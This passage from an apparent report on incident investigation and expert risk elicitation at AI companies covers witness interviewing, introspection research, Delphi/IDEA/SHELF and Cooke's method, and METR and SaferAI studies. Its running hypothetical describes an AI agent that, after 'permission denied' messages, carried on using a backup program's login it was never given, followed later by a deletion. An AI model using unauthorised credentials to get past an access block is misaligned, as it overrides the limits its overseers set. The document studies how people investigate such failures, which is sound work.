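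Next, the witness mentally returns to the scene. Memories are easier to retrieve when current cues resemble those from the original event, so the engineer thinks back to where she was sitting, what else was on her screen and what she was trying to finish. Traditionally the interviewer supplies the prompts ("think about the room"). *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode* (Dando, Dando and colleagues, 2026) compared this with letting witnesses describe or sketch the scene for themselves, and found that the witnesses' own cues led to better recall. An interviewer who has never seen the engineer's screen could therefore ask her to sketch it.

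The interviewer then tells her to report everything, including fragments and things that seem trivial. Witnesses usually leave out what they think the interviewer doesn't need, and they are often wrong about that. One small detail can also bring back another. For example, the colour of a warning box may remind her of the message inside it.

The interviewee then gives her free account, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt. Searching memory takes concentration, and a question about the exact time would break it. Questions also give her information, so the longer the interviewer stays quiet, the more certain he can be that the account is her own.

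When the witness has finished her free account, the interviewer asks about what she has already mentioned, one topic at a time. If she is describing an error message, he asks everything he wants to know about it before moving on, because she has it in mind now and would have to recall it again later. In *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, a study of people who cannot form mental images, interviewers asked only about topics from the free account. Witnesses without mental imagery gave less complete accounts than other people, but no less accurate ones, so an account with little detail is not necessarily evasive.

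Finally, the witness may go through the events in a different order or from a different viewpoint, which can bring up different details. Telling the story backwards also makes it harder to fill gaps with what normally happens. The operator might well fill gaps this way, because his shift consisted of opening a request, glancing at it and approving it sixty times. Changing viewpoint is riskier, because he may start to guess if the interviewer asks what a colleague at the next desk would have seen.

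### How much more people remember

When psychologists pooled 42 studies of the cognitive interview in 1999, with nearly 2,500 interviewees, they found a large gain in correct details (d = 0.87) and a smaller rise in incorrect ones (d = 0.28). The measure *d* compares the gain with how much people normally differ:

d = (average with the new method − average with the comparison method) ÷ standard deviation

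If the standard deviation is 20 correct details, for example, a *d* of 0.87 means about 17 more correct details. Accuracy, the share of reported details that are correct, was 85% with the cognitive interview and 82% with a standard one. A witness who gives 40 details at 82% accuracy gets about 33 right and 7 wrong, while one who gives 60 at 85% gets 51 right and 9 wrong. The second account is much more useful, but it contains more errors. A later review by Memon and colleagues (2010) also found increases in both correct and incorrect details.

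The harm from the extra errors depends on what the company can check. If the engineer misremembers the time of the test run, the company can correct it from the log. But it has no record of what a colleague said at her desk, so a mistake about that may end up in the final report.

Everyone in these experiments was trying to help, and nobody risked a bonus or a friendship by remembering, so the experiments offer no evidence about unwilling witnesses like the manager. The events were also unlike most failures of AI systems. In the aphantasia study, witnesses watched a one-minute film in which two people run out of a shop with a man shouting after them. An agent's failure may stretch over days, consist entirely of text on a screen, and be one of dozens of nearly identical events, which people easily confuse. The large gain in the experiments shows that the techniques can help people recall more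 of what they noticed. The size of the gain for an operator trying to recall one approval among sixty is unknown, but I expect it to be smaller.

### Getting the account early

Memories fade, and there may not be time for a full interview on the night of an incident. Gabbert, Hope and Fisher designed the Self-Administered Interview for this situation. It is a booklet that witnesses complete alone, soon after the event. They follow written instructions to think back to the scene and report everything they remember. They write an account in their own words, add what they can about the people involved, sketch the scene, and note anything else, such as how good their view was. Police forces in Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany have adopted the booklet.

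Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, pooled experiments in which witnesses filled in the booklet within an hour of the event. They looked at how good that first account was and whether writing it improved a later account.

| Comparison | Correct details | Incorrect details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account: booklet against other formats | d = 0.99 | d = 0.75 | d = −0.23 |
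| Later account: earlier booklet against none | d = 0.56 | d = −0.32 (could be chance) | d = 0.36 |

In the first account, the booklet produced about 23 more correct details than a plain request to write down what happened, and about 3 more incorrect ones, so roughly seven in eight of the extra details were right. Horry and colleagues suggest that witnesses using the booklet include more details they are only half sure of. The later accounts are stronger evidence for the booklet because they were both fuller and more accurate.

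A company that already has a good incident form may gain less from the booklet. Nearly all the benefit in first accounts came from comparisons with free recall. In the three comparisons with structured questions, the gain was small (d = 0.21) and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two of the five reviewers, Gabbert and Hope, helped develop the booklet, although studies by its developers did not find significantly larger effects than other people's. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to find larger gains in correct details.

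In one experiment in the review, by Krix and colleagues, some witnesses gave the event their full attention while others had to divide it. Using the booklet, the fully attentive witnesses reported 113 correct details on average and the distracted ones only 50. In a later account, distracted witnesses who had filled in the booklet did no better than those who hadn't (32 correct details against 38). An operator who approves sixty requests a night probably resembles the distracted witnesses.

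Horry and colleagues also cite evidence that the benefit shrinks if witnesses wait a day or more. An AI company could ask everyone on shift to fill in a form before going home, but only if somebody had noticed a problem. The engineer's test run didn't look like an incident until the deletion five weeks later. MacLean and colleagues produced a version of the booklet for workplace incidents in 2019, but Horry and colleagues excluded modified versions, so their figures come from the original police version and mostly from filmed crimes.

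### When witnesses talk to each other first

Colleagues at an AI company will usually have discussed an incident in a chat channel before anyone interviews them. In a 2003 experiment by Gabbert, Memon and Allan, pairs of people believed they had watched the same film but had seen it from different angles, so each saw some things the other could not. Of those who discussed the film before recalling it separately, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner.

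This can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the operator writes in the channel that the agent "went crazy around two", and three colleagues later tell the interviewer that the trouble started at two. The interviewer seems to have four witnesses to the time, but the three colleagues may only be repeating the operator's message.

Writing an account before learning more about the event seems to help. In 8 of the 19 comparisons of later accounts in Horry and colleagues' review, witnesses had received further information, for instance from leading questions or a talk with another witness, and the booklet's benefit was not detectably smaller in those studies. When it is too late to write an account first, the interviewer can still ask of each important detail, "Did you see that yourself, or did you learn it afterwards?" People can often tell, though not always.

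Keeping witnesses apart permanently would also lose useful details. In a small study of witnesses to incidents that included a police shooting, real investigators interviewed five pairs, first separately and then together. The joint interviews added an average of 131 new details, more than half of which were highly relevant to the investigation. A company can get the benefits of both by recording separate accounts first and bringing people together afterwards.

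### Recovering cues and choices

The cognitive interview was designed to find out what happened. Incident reviewers also need to know how the situation looked to the person involved, such as what an engineer noticed and what she thought it meant. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method to draw out this kind of account while studying fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how the interviewer goes over a single incident with the person several times.

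The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident in which experience mattered. The expert tells the story from start to finish with few interruptions. Together they then build a timeline of events, often with a map, and sort out gaps and contradictions. On the next pass, the interviewer looks for moments when the expert's understanding changed and asks what prompted each one. The last pass covers the decision points, where the expert or somebody else could have acted differently.

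On these later passes, interviewers ask specific questions about what the expert saw or heard, what information was missing, and what a less experienced person might have done. They also ask about similar cases. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. If he had only been asked to describe the fire, he might have mentioned the order but not the billboard.

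AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, guidance from an American health research agency, follows a similar sequence, and its timeline includes thoughts and perceptions as well as physical events such as alarms. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, recommend such methods for uncertain and complex work where the thinking is hard to put into words. The closest precedent for an AI company is probably in *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, which describes a study of experts who debug complex computer systems.

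The evidence for the critical decision method differs from the evidence for the cognitive interview, because no film shows what a fire commander noticed. Klein and MacGregor report that the people they interviewed were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the results, but people may also be pleased with an account that makes them look more perceptive than they were. They also found that memory for critical incidents seemed good even after a year, partly because people had thought about and discussed them. The experiment with the two films is a reason to be wary of this finding, since discussion can change a memory as well as preserve it.

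They also admit that the cues behind fast decisions were particularly hard to recover, because experts often recognize a situation without being aware of which cues they relied on. Routine work is even harder to recall because so much of it is automatic. The method therefore suits the engineer, who had to decide how to respond to something unusual, much better than the operator.

### Whether people can say why

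Even a willing witness with a good memory may be wrong about her own reasons. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson gathered evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. One of their examples is an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. When Maier asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord even after persistent questioning.

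Maier also gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the real one. All of them sincerely said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had played no part, which was plausible but wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in other situations. People were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present, but insisted the others had made no difference. Insomniacs who took a dummy pill fell asleep faster if they believed it caused the symptoms of insomnia, apparently because they blamed the pill for their restlessness. But they credited their better sleep to a finished exam or an improving relationship. By analogy, an operator who approved a request because the previous fifty were harmless might sincerely say he approved it because the wording looked fine.

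Nisbett and Wilson chose many of the situations in their studies because they expected people to be wrong, although they say this attempt to favour their hypothesis mostly failed. Their conclusions are still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread their best-known study, about how people choose stockings, because they mistake what introspection is supposed to report on.

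The most useful reply for an interviewer is *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), which argues that people can report what they were attending to at the time if they still remember it. Errors arise when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. An engineer who is asked "What did the message say?" has to remember it, but if she is asked "Why didn't the message worry you?" she may have to come up with a theory about herself. Ericsson and Simon note that in Nisbett and Wilson's studies such theories were no more accurate than an observer's.

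They also distinguished questions about a particular occasion from questions about what people generally do. "How do you check requests?" invites the operator to describe a procedure, perhaps the official one. "Tell me about the last request you approved that night" at least directs him to a real event. But Ericsson and Simon warn that memory for individual occasions fades over a long series and that repeated tasks become automatic, so he may remember little. Specific answers also deserve more trust than general ones. Almost anyone could say that they "looked into it", but if the engineer says that she opened the permissions file and found two entries for the same program, the reviewer has something to check.

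Answers to good questions still need checking. Experiments in which people described their own thinking after a task have found substantial forgetting or invention, even on simple problems.

### An interview with the engineer

Suppose a reviewer interviews the engineer a week after the deletion. He has the log of her test run but keeps it closed. The log shows that the agent got a "permission denied" message at 3.12 p.m. and another at 3.31, continued at 3.32 using a backup program's login, and received new instructions from the engineer at 4.05.

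After some small talk, he begins, "Take me back to the afternoon of that test run. Tell me where you were and what you were working on, and draw the screen if it helps. Then tell me everything you remember, even if it seems trivial. I won't interrupt. If you don't know something, please say so rather than guess."

She says she was rushing to finish before a demonstration. The agent got a "permission denied" message and "carried on under something else's name", so she rewrote its instructions straight away and the behaviour stopped. While drawing the screen, she remembers that the name ended in "backup".

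The reviewer follows up only on what she has said. He asks her to tell him more about the other name, then asks what she did next. Once they have a rough timeline, he goes back to when she saw the name and asks what she thought was happening. She says an older test system had let several programs share one login, so she assumed somebody had left the old settings in place. He asks what a newcomer to the team would have thought. She says a newcomer would probably have reported it, not knowing about the old system.

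This is the most valuable thing she tells him, and no log contains it. Other engineers who remember the old system may be dismissing the same warning sign. When he finally asks why she didn't write anything down, he records her answer as her own explanation, not as an established cause.

The reviewer opens the log only after writing up her account. He asks her what matches, what doesn't and what it brings back. She hadn't mentioned the first "permission denied" message, and she had remembered changing the instructions "straight away" when 33 minutes had passed. When she sees the gap, she remembers running the task once more to see whether the agent would do it again. The reviewer notes that she remembered this after seeing the log, and looks for a record of the extra run. The experiments described above didn't test when to show people logs, but those on witnesses who talk to each other suggest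 that it is safer to wait.

A leading interview could cover the same ground in a quarter of the time:

| Stage | Open version | Leading version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Tell me everything you remember." | "Tell me about the security breach." |
| The login | "Tell me more about the other name." | "Did it take the administrator's login?" |
| Her reaction | "What did you think was happening?" | "You realized it was dangerous, didn't you?" |
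| The instructions | "What did you do next?" | "So the instructions were too loose?" |
| The log | Reviewer opens it after writing up her account | Reviewer opens it before the first question |

In the leading version, she reads the log first and repeats its times with confidence. She agrees that the instructions were too loose, which sounds reasonable and is also what she fixed. Her account matches the log perfectly, but the reviewer can't tell how much of it she remembers. She never mentions the old shared login, because he asks nothing that would prompt her to.

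## Structured methods for eliciting expert probabilities

A good interview can recover what the engineer saw in her test run. The AI company also needs to know how likely its agent is to take another program's login again. Memory techniques can't help with a future event, so the engineer can only offer a judgement. That judgement is most useful as a number, because "unlikely" might mean 1 in 10 to her and 1 in 10,000 to the executive who reads it.

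### Feynman's pieces of paper

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The commission learned that a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed, that engineers had written urgent warnings about the seals, and that NASA's senior managers said they knew nothing of the problem. In a lecture on the inquiry, Feynman (1987) recalls wondering whether engineers and managers were as out of touch with each other elsewhere. He asked to meet a few of the engineers who worked on the shuttle's main engines, without any managers.

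Managers came anyway, with a 123-page presentation. After two hours they had covered 20 pages, so Feynman asked whether engineers and managers saw the engines differently. "No, of course not," said a middle manager, Mr Lovingood. Feynman gave each person a piece of paper and asked for the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then 100% minus a tiny amount, and finally put the tiny amount at 1 in 100,000.

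The direct question had produced a denial, but written estimates a few minutes later showed a 500-fold disagreement. Because the engineers wrote their estimates privately, each committed to a figure before hearing anyone else's, and nobody had to be the first to contradict a manager aloud. The answers weren't anonymous, though. Feynman showed them to Lovingood, who could see which three engineers were in the room, so an engineer who feared for his job could still have written 1 in 100,000.

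Engineers disagreed widely about the risk of shuttle engine failure, so the case doesn't simply show that engineers know the risks and managers don't. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman writes that engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which manufactured the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman also found that engineers and managers communicated well about the shuttle's computers.

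Feynman could compare some of the estimates with a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which sounds more like a requirement than an estimate.

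The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

### Candid insiders can be wrong

The engineers' figures compare well with that record, but candid, experienced people can still misjudge their own work. The clearest example in AI is a randomized trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a person's work.

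Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. Afterwards they reported their time on each task, and at the end of the study they estimated how much AI had helped overall.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time taken |
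|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they later reported (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without). But they got the direction of AI's effect wrong, and several months of experience barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI has to guess how long she would have taken without it, so her answer comes from a theory rather than from memory, like the answers people gave Nisbett and Wilson about their own motives.

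The slowdown estimate is now out of date because it concerned the AI tools of early 2025, and it had a wide confidence interval, from 2% to 39%. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

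METR regards these figures as unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger.

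After the follow-up trial, METR now believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, partly because they said so in conversation. But it still warns that individual reports of very large gains can be unreliable, and the trial was too distorted to show whether people had become better at judging their own gains. By autumn 2026 the evidence for acceleration was broader. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment which found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and which tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

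The wording of the question also affects the answers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times. When METR asked instead how much more *valuable* people's work had become, the medians for three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because workers can use AI to build a dashboard in a tenth of the time, but might not have bothered to build it without AI. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

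METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a better overall view. That could work for productivity, but in Feynman's meeting the manager gave the number that made no sense. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly because of similar doubts about calibration.

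### Three ways to question a panel

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an engineer is well calibrated, about one in five of the events she gives a 20% chance will happen. Structured expert elicitation tries to get well-calibrated probabilities from a group by using a fixed protocol to collect, check and combine judgements.

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest of the common protocols, during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) identifies its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymized feedback and controlled interaction. A coordinator sends every expert the same question, and each answers separately and gives reasons. The coordinator then circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their answers, a process that may continue for several rounds. An engineer can read her team lead's argument without knowing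 that it is his. But agreement in the last round doesn't prove accuracy, because people may move towards the middle just to avoid standing out.

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified form of Delphi. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, uses it. Suppose the AI company asks five people: "If the agent gets a 'permission denied' message in 1,000 separate runs, in how many will it continue with a login that nobody gave it?"

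1. *Investigate.* Each person studies the evidence and answers alone. The engineer gives a lowest plausible value of 10, a highest of 60 and a best guess of 20. She is 70% confident that the true number lies between 10 and 60.
2. *Discuss.* The five compare figures and reasons. It turns out that one of them was counting runs in which the agent asks for a login and gets it. They clarify the question but don't have to agree on an answer.
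3. *Estimate.* Each person gives a second, private set of numbers.
4. *Aggregate.* The coordinator combines the second set mathematically.

Asking people how confident they are in their own range is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the resulting ranges aren't directly comparable, since one person may be 70% sure and another 95%. A common fix is to stretch or shrink each range to the same confidence level. To turn the engineer's 70% range into a 90% range, the coordinator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 90 ÷ 70, which gives a range of about 7 to 71. For convenience, this method assumes that her range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which may not be true of her.

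In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, people first write down private judgements, such as a middle value and the points that divide the range into equally likely parts. A facilitator shows the results and leads a discussion. The group then has to agree on a single probability distribution, the one an impartial observer might reasonably hold after listening to them all. This forces people to engage with each other's evidence, but a confident executive could dominate the discussion. At the AI company, the facilitator would need to be someone who doesn't report to anybody in the room.

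| Protocol | Contact between experts | Where the final number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | A summary of the last round |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two private rounds | A mathematical combination of the second round |
| SHELF | Facilitated discussion after private judgements | A distribution the group agrees on |

### Scoring a forecast honestly

A protocol can help people think, but it gives them no particular reason to write down what they believe. A proper scoring rule, which is a formula for rewarding forecasts, gives them a reason because they expect to do best by stating their true belief. Unlike the Bayesian truth serum, it requires someone to eventually find out what happened.

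The simplest example is the quadratic rule. If the engineer states a probability *p*, her penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Suppose that she really believes the probability is *q*. Her expected penalty is then:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the second term on the right, since it depends only on what she believes. The first term is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.25 for saying 10% to please her team lead.

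Some scoring formulas that look sensible reward experts for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the distance between an expert's forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If she believed the event had a 30% chance of happening, forecasting 30% would give her an expected penalty of 0.42, but forecasting 0% would give her only 0.30.

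Scoring rules are easy to get wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues offered most of the outside experts $50 × (1 − error²) for their forecasts, but never less than zero. They note in a footnote that this floor makes the rule improper, but they kept it because it was simple. An error of 0.5 costs a forecaster $12.50 and an error of 1 costs the full $50, but an error of 2 costs no more than an error of 1. A forecaster who thinks a huge effect is possible therefore has less reason to account for it fully in the forecast.

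The quadratic rule has a more serious weakness for rare disasters. Suppose Lovingood had privately believed in a 1 in 100 chance of failure but said 1 in 100,000. His expected penalty would have risen by only about 0.0001, or half a cent on a $50 prize. A logarithmic rule is much harsher because the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the failure occurred, he would lose 11.5 points for having said 1 in 100,000, compared with 4.6 for 1 in 100. But that larger penalty applies only once a failure occurs, and most years won't have one.

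### Cooke's seed questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to score experts without waiting for the answers to the real questions. In his classical model, the organizer mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organizer knows or will soon learn. An AI company's seed question might be how many of last month's 4,000 test runs ended in a "permission denied" message. The organizer then gives more weight on the real questions to experts who did well on the seed questions.

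For each seed, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 45% chance of falling between low and middle, a 45% chance between middle and high, and a 5% chance above the high value. With *N* seeds, the organizer counts the share *s* that actually landed in each of these four intervals and compares it with the expected share *p*:

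D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. The organizer approximates it from a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

Wide ranges are easy to get right, so the model also gives an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the full span of plausible answers. The weight is proportional to calibration × information, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Here is an invented panel with ten seeds, assumed information scores and a cut-off of 0.05:

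| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 64% |
| Security researcher | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Manager | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside the manager's ranges, when only one should have. His ranges are the narrowest, so he would sound the most expert in a meeting. The calibration score counts far more than the information score because it varies over orders of magnitude.

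Ten seed questions are not many, however. The engineer's calibration score is nearly three times the security researcher's, even though the two differ by the position of only one answer.

### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

The obvious alternative is to weight all experts equally. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches in 2017 using 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study, but the test favored them because it used the same seed questions that had produced the weights.

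They therefore also calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Their calibration on the unseen questions was worse, but their much narrower ranges made up for it. A company that mainly fears being surprised by a disaster may be better off with wider ranges that contain the truth more often.

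The dispute is older than that study. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed at a time from 14 studies, calculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the removed seed. He found no statistically reliable advantage for performance weights over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers the expert's weight when the test uses that question. The objection has some merit, but so does Clemen's worry that the weights partly reflect luck. Performance weights seem worth using alongside equal weights, and a company could calculate both from the same answers.

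The averaging method can matter as much as the weights. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the probabilities from Feynman's four respondents is about 1 in 270. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1 in 950.

Letting people revise their answers after a discussion is less disputed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the discussion stage of IDEA improved accuracy. But that research concerned questions with checkable answers, which most questions about AI risk don't have yet.

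### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

That last paper describes a SaferAI pilot study of how AI might help criminals write malware. SaferAI invited twenty experts in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question.

The experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark for AI models. The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest a model could reliably solve, and estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

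The organizers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. On average, the experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. They disagreed widely, and the starting figure may have kept everyone's answer closer to 25%. The organizers also excluded two experts who had misread the question, as later conversations confirmed. Both were specialists answering a carefully written question with a moderator present. An AI company that only sends its staff a form would probably not notice such a mistake.

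SaferAI then tried something more ambitious. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each one multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine attack models, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, went through a full two-round IDEA study. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for about 50 estimates, with a range and a rationale for every one. Experts with a talent for forecasting led an online discussion between the rounds. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single attack model, which helps explain why so few experts agreed.

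The experts' probability estimates were much closer together than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers. The spread in the quantity estimates also grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group, by correlating the distance of each expert's estimates from the group's average with the width of the expert's ranges. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were nearly as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. These correlations don't measure calibration, because an expert who disagrees with the group might be right. Other answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a value three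 times lower than the figure supplied for a world without AI, and another gave the same number for every level of AI capability.

Because experts are scarce, SaferAI also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so if the simulated panel were 70% lower on all three quantities and equal on the probability, its total would be about 37 times lower. In the actual study, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

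The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is little reassurance because all five were the same model. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the study's exact numbers for decisions for now, and see them as a way for experts to find out where they disagree. The study does this well, because anyone who doubts the total can find the factor they would change.

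### Risks that nobody has seen

SaferAI weighted its experts equally rather than using Cooke's weights, which depend on seed questions. Good seed questions are hard to find for a kind of attack that has rarely happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on AI-linked harm to validate such models.

A company can always write seeds about something nearby, such as last month's test runs or the results of an evaluation that hasn't come out yet, but skill at those may not carry over to the real question. If an organizer of METR's trial had used the lengths of ordinary tasks as seeds, the developers would have looked like competent forecasters, and the organizer would have trusted their forecasts of AI's effect, which were wrong about its direction. Seeds need to share what makes the real question difficult. For the agent, that means asking how often it met a restriction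 in tests the panel hasn't seen, and also how often it worked around one.

Breaking a large question into steps also helps. Nobody has a record of agents causing a catastrophe, but a company can record how often agents find stray logins and how often monitors catch them doing so. Experts then have to guess at fewer steps, although a missing step can still make the whole answer wrong.

A larger panel is a weaker remedy than it seems, because experts read the same papers and talk to the same people. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts are worth only this many independent ones:

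n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, nine experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand provide barely as much as 2. In METR's trial, economists and machine-learning experts gave almost identical forecasts, 39% and 38%, despite coming from different fields. A coordinator would have welcomed the agreement, but both groups were wrong. It makes more sense to add a few people who know different things than many who know the same things. For the agent, the travel firm's night operator might be a better sixth member than another engineer, because he knows how quickly people approve requests at two in the morning.

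These methods don't deal with people who have a reason to want a particular answer. An engineer with $500,000 in company shares won't change her forecast for a $50 prize. Seed questions don't reveal her bias either. She has no stake in them, so she can answer them all honestly, earn a high weight, and then skew the one estimate that could delay a release.

Excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who know the system. The company can instead ask them for evidence and reasons, and let people without shares or a role in the release supply the final probabilities. If it wants estimates from both groups, it should report them separately. A single average of Feynman's four answers would have looked like a moderate estimate of the engines' risk, and readers would not have known that the manager's estimate and his engineers' differed 500-fold.

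## Staff surveys in AI companies' risk assessments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had treated failure on automated tests as evidence that its models were not dangerously capable. It came to rely on staff surveys because its newest models were passing those tests. AI companies' survey questions, such as whether a model could replace a junior colleague, are vaguer than Feynman's question about the probability of an engine failure, where everyone in the room knew what an engine failure was. Even candid, well-informed answers are hard to use if respondents have understood the question differently.

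### Testing a question on a few people first

Cognitive question testing can catch such misunderstandings before a survey goes out. To answer a draft question such as "How much more productive does AI make you?", an engineer at an AI company has to understand the question, recall some relevant work, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to the options on the form.

An employee estimating how much AI has improved her productivity can go wrong at each stage of answering. She may take "productive" to mean how much code she writes, when the company means how much useful work she does. She may remember when AI saved her a day of work but forget the day she spent fixing its mistakes. To judge the difference, she has to imagine how the same month would have gone without AI. And if the form offers nothing between "no change" and "twice as productive", she can't report a gain of 30%.

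A tester asks a few people to think aloud as they answer the survey. An engineer might say, "Well, I rewrote the old tests on Tuesday, and that would have taken me two weeks, so ten times? But that was one day. Call it four." The tester learns that she started from a single task and then lowered the figure by feel, though her "four" would have looked like a measurement on the finished form.

People skip steps when they think aloud, so the tester also asks follow-up questions, known as probes:

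| Stage | Probe | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "What did 'productive' mean to you there?" | People are measuring different things |
| Recall | "Which days were you thinking of?" | One memorable day stands for a month |
| Judgement | "How did you get from those days to four?" | The number is a guess about a month without AI |
| Response | "Was there an answer you wanted to give but couldn't find?" | The options leave out what people think |

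The probes ask what the respondent was thinking of rather than why she gave her answer, for the reasons Ericsson and Simon gave about verbal reports in general.

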